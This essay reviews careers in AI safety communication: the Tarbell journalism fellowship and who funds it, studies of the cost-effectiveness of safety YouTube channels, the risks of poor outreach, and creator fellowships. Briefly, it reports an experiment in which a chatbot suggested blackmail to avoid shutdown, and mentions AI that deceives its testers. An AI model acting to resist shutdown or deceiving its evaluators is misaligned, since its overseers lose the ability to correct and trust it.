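Of Tarbell's first seven fellows, three worked at *Time*, one worked at Coda and another freelanced with the *New Yorker*. Jakub Kraus, who covered AI for Lawfare as a fellow, went on to edit the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who had been interviewed by several fellows, wrote in a review on Manifund that they were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but asked better questions. Hobbhahn said they had read the paper, pressed for its limitations and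 made far fewer factual errors than other journalists. This is one source's impression, and Hobbhahn was recommending a $10,000 donation at the time. But it is direct evidence that newcomers can do the job well, and Hobbhahn was not praising them for agreeing. Another donor, Marcus Abramovitch, took it as a good sign that a couple of people had praised Tarbell's reporters, but worried somewhat that Tarbell wanted to grow extremely fast and had not been very cost-effective.

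In October 2026 Tarbell began to fund newsrooms as well as individuals. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* on the news site Semafor, reported that Tarbell had pledged $10 million by the end of 2027. The money could pay for new reporting teams, among other things (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*), which could create jobs for fellows to move into. The first grant was less likely to help newcomers. According to Editor & Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, it was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who already had a large audience from their previous show. A separate $250,000 will help an NPR desk expand its coverage of AI, money and politics.

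### Who pays for the reporting

Most of Tarbell's money comes from people who worry about AI. Manifund lists about $26 million in grants since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds work on AI risk. Another 8% came from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

In October 2025, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* reported that at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas in its legal battle with Elon Musk and saw them as intimidation. A Tarbell fellow wrote the article, which mentioned the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI risks and had given money to Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and that NBC quietly added a disclosure.

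The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, less than 1% of Tarbell's recorded funding. Its notice, *Tarbell* (2025), says the money was for grants to established journalists, which Tarbell runs separately from the fellowship. But the notice also describes the purpose as reporting on "current & future harms from AI", so OpenAI could reasonably point out that this donor wanted a particular kind of story.

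The Washington Examiner made a broader complaint after reviewing the 2025 fellows' work and finding that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. Its examples include chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating and the energy used by data centres, all of which an ordinary technology desk would cover. The article gives no totals and does not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, which would be a fairer test of bias. It found some favourable stories but added that the same reporters often wrote negative ones.

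Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that Tarbell never directs coverage and that fellows and their editors have complete autonomy. Tani accepted that fellows were editorially independent and had produced scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but advised editors to think twice before accepting reporters paid by an outside organisation with a point of view. Semafor had itself taken a fellow earlier that year and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

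In a more candid defence, Bernath wrote that Tarbell is not an advocacy organisation and often funds reporting that its staff disagree with or consider less important. One reason is that the staff are probably wrong about some things and would not find out by supporting only people who agree with them. Another is that if Tarbell filled newsrooms with reporters who wrote only about extinction, people would accuse it of manipulating journalism, "and they'd be right". Editors are also far more interested in ordinary AI stories.

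These answers address the charge that donors dictate stories, for which none of the critics produced evidence, but they do less to answer concerns about selection. Tarbell tests and interviews applicants before newsrooms meet them, and its donors decide that a struggling newsroom gets a reporter on AI rather than, say, the courts. In its appeal to EA Forum readers for the 2026 round, Tarbell also wrote that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", which sounds more like advocacy than Bernath's account does. The social circle is also small. 80,000 Hours praises a 2022 *Time* cover story that introduced readers to effective altruism. Its writer, Naina Bajekal, is now communications director at Coefficient Giving, and *Time* has hosted four Tarbell fellows. None of this shows that anyone slanted a story, but it explains why outsiders are suspicious.

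AI companies pay for journalism too. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism and puts its cash gifts to newsrooms at $25 million, close to the total Manifund records for Tarbell. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported a further $5 million and $3 million in technology credits for the American Journalism Project. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, urged caution about OpenAI's money despite having long resisted vetting donors for their politics. A newsroom that bans some donors, Tofel argues, invites doubts about whether it can cover them fairly.

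The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* goes further and accuses technology companies of capturing the media through grants while pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives". The Center's own fellowship gives nine reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate present-day effects of AI. The Center associates talk of extinction with the industry, while the Washington Examiner associates it with the industry's opponents. Since funders on several sides have a stake in the coverage, routinely disclosing their money seems more practical than refusing it all. NBC could have printed its disclosure before OpenAI complained.

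Comments on Michel's post raised the question of whether Tarbell really wants reporters who disagree with its donors. Michel had complained that many outlets dismiss AGI, AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as marketing hype. A commenter replied that it would be a "huge mistake" to make support for journalism depend on views about AGI, because scepticism about rapid progress is legitimate and sceptics are useful at documenting AI's failures. Michel called this fair and conceded that the charge of hype was "not baseless", but still thought most articles either accepted companies' claims or rejected them wholesale.

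Another reader agreed and added that an article predicting explosive progress by 2027 and one calling AI "fancy autocomplete" could both be excellent if they gave their reasons. Someone else suspected the real problem was sceptics who never engaged with the arguments. Judging applicants by their reasoning would let Tarbell support good sceptics, but assessors tend to find arguments for their own view more persuasive, and Bernath, for one, openly believes AI might cause human extinction.

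## The case for more public explainers and video makers

Public explainers can argue for a conclusion, which reporters are not supposed to do, and they can reach an audience without an editor's permission. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, made the case for this work in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023). He wrote that very few people understand some of the most important ideas about AI, and that the subject often feels too "weird" to bring up. Each credible person who discusses it makes it easier for others to discuss, he argued, so a small increase in awareness could lead to further increases.

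Karnofsky argued that communicators should equip their audience to hold a reasonable position in a detailed discussion, which is more demanding than getting them to agree that AI safety matters. To show how a message can go wrong, Karnofsky imagined telling a friend that AI will be very powerful and that building it carelessly is dangerous. The friend may accept only the first point, which is easier to grasp, and rush to help the right country or company build powerful AI first. Karnofsky reported seeing this happen several times, but did not say where, and worried most about national security officials. Karnofsky thought better messages explain why an AI system might threaten the people who built it, and why one that behaves well in tests might be deceiving its testers.

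None of this is an argument for leaving research. Karnofsky doubted that most readers could become groundbreaking alignment researchers, but he thought that those who could should generally do so.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, made public communication and policy its top priority, though it continued some technical research. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI explained that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. By the end of 2024 it was setting up new teams and had reserves for about two years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI later published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence for general readers. MIRI's reasoning depends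 on a low estimate of what more alignment research would achieve, rather than on a shortage of communicators, so people who reject that estimate have little reason to follow MIRI.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* calls advocacy careers "often neglected", because a research paper does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. 80,000 Hours had heard that advocacy groups sometimes struggle to find great candidates, and cites a survey of leaders that may be the February 2026 summit poll. Michael Dickens's review of the field for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also found policy advocacy and communication neglected. But 80,000 Hours gives advocacy the same "sometimes recommended" rating as journalism, and warns that the job market is small and hard to enter without experience.

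Much of the work it recommends is also very different from making videos. Its main example of success is SB 53, a California AI transparency law that advocates helped pass by negotiating with legislators. One expert told 80,000 Hours, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages."

### What a dollar of video buys

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen made the main attempt to measure what public explainers achieve. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared channels by this formula:

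**quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost**

Qa measures how important the audience is, where 1 represents a random person in the world. Qf measures how well the video conveys an important message, where 1 represents an average Robert Miles video. Qm measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1. Cost is the total including unpaid work at a market rate, minus any income from advertising and sponsorship.

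Abramovitch estimated that Miles's channel had 31.6 million viewer minutes and cost $1 million over ten years, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. He gave its audience a weight of 12 because everyone he asked about AI safety YouTubers named Miles first, and three people said they worked in the field because of the videos. With the other two weights at 1, the channel scores about 380. With an audience weight of 4, which Abramovitch gave the animation channel Rational Animations, it would score about 126. The study puts good channels at roughly 150 to 300, so changing the audience weight from 12 to 4 moves Miles's channel from above that range to below it.

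Miles then corrected the data. His videos, including his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computing channel, had about 144 million viewer minutes, and his grants totaled only about $300,000. Those figures give a score of over 5,700. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of unpaid time, and at that cost the score is about 1,700.

The score also depends on how income is treated. Abramovitch put the cost of Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, at $750,000 and its income at $500,000. Subtracting income from cost leaves $250,000, which triples the podcast's score, but the formula gives no sensible result for a channel that makes a profit.

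The study ranked Cognitive Revolution and Drew Spartz's channel AI Species near the top, along with well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. The debate show Doom Debates was third from bottom, and Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips scored only 18. Trazzi said that the study had underestimated the viewing tenfold and overstated the cost threefold, and that his score should have been 389. Abramovitch accepted data corrections in general but defended the cost estimate.

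Dickens used the original data to rank the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's clips rose to first with 217 views per dollar, compared with 36 for AI in Context, 80,000 Hours' channel. When Dickens combined views and minutes using their geometric mean, AI in Context came first and the clips fifth. Doom Debates came last in both rankings.

The choice between views and minutes depends on whether a viewer's hundredth minute is worth as much as the first. Dickens thought the hundredth was worth far less. Abramovitch replied that nobody changes career because of a one-minute clip, and Spartz pointed out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short videos than for long ones. These prices are decent evidence about influence, but they measure how readily viewers buy things.

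Trazzi's broader objection, in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, was that a single ranking makes little sense because the channels have different aims. Some videos introduce the subject, some ask viewers to do something, and some inform people already in the field. Trazzi also wanted to count the actions viewers took. A small channel called Siliconversations made one video urging viewers to email their political representatives about AI, which led to over 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. Trazzi believed that a Rational Animations video made with the campaign group ControlAI had produced far fewer emails from 1.4 million views.

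This is a good reason to compare like with like, but counting emails favours whichever effect is quickest to count. Trazzi conceded that a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

A more basic limitation for someone deciding whether to become a video maker is that the study measures average results, as Abramovitch acknowledged, not what one more creator would add. It also covers channels that people had heard of, and a newcomer's channel could easily remain unknown. Chen also had an interest in the answer. In the version on Manifund's site, he wrote that Manifund already funded such videos and might start a fellowship for creators. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* soon advertised the proposed fellowship by citing "approximately 120 viewer minutes" per dollar.

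### AI in Context

80,000 Hours has published fuller accounts of its own costs. AI in Context's first long video retold *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes human abilities. Its second was about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler".

| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
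| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Reported cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. Both videos did far better than that, but the first got more than three times as much viewing per dollar as the second, even though the same team made both. One successful video is therefore a poor guide to how the next will do, let alone to what a beginner would achieve. The second video later passed three million views, and 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reported that the video team had doubled to four people.

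80,000 Hours also guessed that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and probably pay less attention, though they probably would not have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. At 1/3, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost about $0.33 with the first video and $1.17 with the second. At 1/300, it cost about $33 and $117. 80,000 Hours considered even the pessimistic figures competitive with its other programmes. But the hundredfold range is much wider than the gap between most of the channels Abramovitch and Chen ranked.

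Neither study measured whether viewers changed their beliefs or careers, or whether any policy changed as a result. One critic compared counting viewer minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases they prevent. The AI in Context team agreed that it had no final measure of impact and called this its biggest open question.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works mostly through traditional media, surveyed people exposed to its material and found that an average of 22% lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. From this, it estimated that it had changed the minds of 1.8 million people, but its audience figures came mainly from newspaper circulation, and its founder said they might be too high. In *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot study of 100 people, short explainers increased concern about AI and support for regulating it.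 These results make it likely that explanations can change opinions, but they don't show that people acted on their new opinions.

### Harm from bad outreach

AISafety.info warns in *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?* that poor outreach can do more harm than good and some people should not attempt it. Miles releases a video only if it will be the best on its topic in some respect or for some audience. AISafety.info suggests a lower standard for podcasts and an even lower one for talks. It advises beginners to start with small projects and ask people they trust for criticism. It also thinks the field may have been too cautious. Most people will now hear about AI risk from somebody, so a new video is less likely to give them a bad first impression and more likely to correct or worsen the one they have.

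80,000 Hours says that lawmakers have little time and may refuse to see other groups after one bad meeting. It also says that too much caution can lead advocates to play down a serious problem. Both claims are plausible, but nobody has measured how often outreach does lasting damage.

The most serious accusation came after someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a Molotov cocktail. OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among those who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). A Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. That is weak evidence that the book influenced the attack, and Yudkowsky has written that only lawful means can prevent superintelligence. Still, if millions of people hear that everyone may die, some of them will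 be unstable.

Simplified messages are a more ordinary problem. Spartz told creators about a video on an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, after which it reached 10 million views. The example shows how much a creator can gain by leading with the most frightening detail. Abramovitch and Chen's formula would do little to discourage this, because a video whose title brings in twenty times as many viewers could lose nine-tenths of its fidelity score and still get a higher overall score.

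A commenter made a related complaint about the *AI 2027* video, arguing that 80,000 Hours should have told viewers how heavily the scenario relied on its authors' judgement and that many AI researchers disagreed with it. 80,000 Hours had opened the channel with a story because it thought a general argument about existential risk would require more trust from viewers who didn't know the organisation. Another commenter thought specific predictions require more trust than an argument whose assumptions are stated. That seems right for persuading careful viewers, though a story is probably better at keeping people watching.

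Lizka, replying to Karnofsky on the EA Forum, defended simplifying the case for caution as long as it stays accurate. An impressive AI demonstration needs no explanation, but the reasons to worry are often in technical texts, so people arguing for caution need a short version. Another reader thought more nuance would only slow the message down, and that adding a call to fund safety research would be enough to keep people from concluding that they should race.

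### Whether awareness is still scarce

When Karnofsky wrote, ChatGPT was two months old. Many people now worry about AI without any help from the field. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a 2026 NBC News poll in which voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The wording of the question matters, since a poll by *The Argument* magazine found that 39% of voters thought AI's effect on society was positive and 33% negative. But the public has clearly noticed AI.

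Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's plan for approaching lawmakers, replies that most people and policymakers have still not heard the central claims about superintelligence and extinction. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, described a "massive awareness gap" to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on relationships.

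That ranking fits Alfour's view, but people might also rank extinction last because they have heard the argument and don't believe it. The Inquirer reported that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. More communicators are needed to reach people who have never heard the argument, but those who have rejected it need better arguments, or may be right. A survey that distinguished the two groups would be more useful to the field than another estimate of views.

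Transformer's article proposes starting with worries people already have, such as surveillance and job losses, which could lead to a discussion of people losing control over AI. Some in the field have feared that talking about surveillance and jobs would crowd out extinction risk altogether.

The choice of audience is therefore at least as important as the number of communicators. A video for the general public is an indirect way to reach lawmakers who have not heard the argument, unless it gets viewers to contact them, as Siliconversations did. One expert told 80,000 Hours that advocates should be "laser focused" on which people they want to take which action. The AI in Context team was not yet concentrating on a target audience because it first wanted to find out whether it could make good videos.

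An organisation can also reach people by paying someone they already watch. ControlAI's own channel had little more than 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme, got 1.8 million. The sponsorship reached those viewers even though Green said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. Sponsorship doesn't suit every organisation, and 80,000 Hours reduced its spending on it after an internal analysis. But ControlAI's figures suggest that a field with money but no audience may gain more from paying established creators than from training new ones.

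### Creator fellowships and grants

Most people the Frame Fellowship trains already have some experience. Akshyae Singh, who founded it with Chen, called the field "heavily talent bottlenecked" in *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* (2026). More than 150 people applied for the first round, which took 11 fellows to San Francisco for eight weeks from January 2026. They produced over 260 pieces of content with an estimated seven million views. Afterwards, 60% received funding, contracts or partnerships from groups such as ControlAI, BlueDot and the Future of Life Institute.

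Mateus De Sousa, for example, got work on content strategy at Seismic and a year's funding from the Future of Life Institute. Veronica Hylak won a contract with the Center for AI Safety. Trazzi, also a fellow, organised a protest of more than 200 people outside AI companies' offices.

These outcomes are better than a certificate and show that some organisations will pay for this work. Singh did not compare the fellows with rejected applicants, some of whom may have grown just as fast. The approach also differs from Miles's. Eleven people made 260 pieces in eight weeks, about three a week each, and few of those can have been the best on their topic. Singh wanted fellows to make more videos and test more ideas. This is a sensible way to learn, but it means they make their early mistakes in public.

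The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* funds creators directly. It had supported 30 projects by April 2026, though that number doesn't measure what they achieved. According to its application form, it planned to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, which is a substantial sum for a small field. The Institute describes AI companies as "recklessly racing", so viewers are likely to ask whether creators who take its money are doing advocacy.

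Frame's second round took 14 fellows from hundreds of applicants and ran from 7 September to 15 November 2026. According to Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows*, they included an investigative reporter, a former CNBC correspondent and the founder of a media company with over a million subscribers. Few of them needed to learn to make videos. Frame arranged for several to work with organisations in the field, including MATS and the Center for AI Safety. This could reduce the mutual distrust that BlueDot described, because each side can judge the other before anyone offers a job. It is too early to know how many of these placements will lead to jobs.
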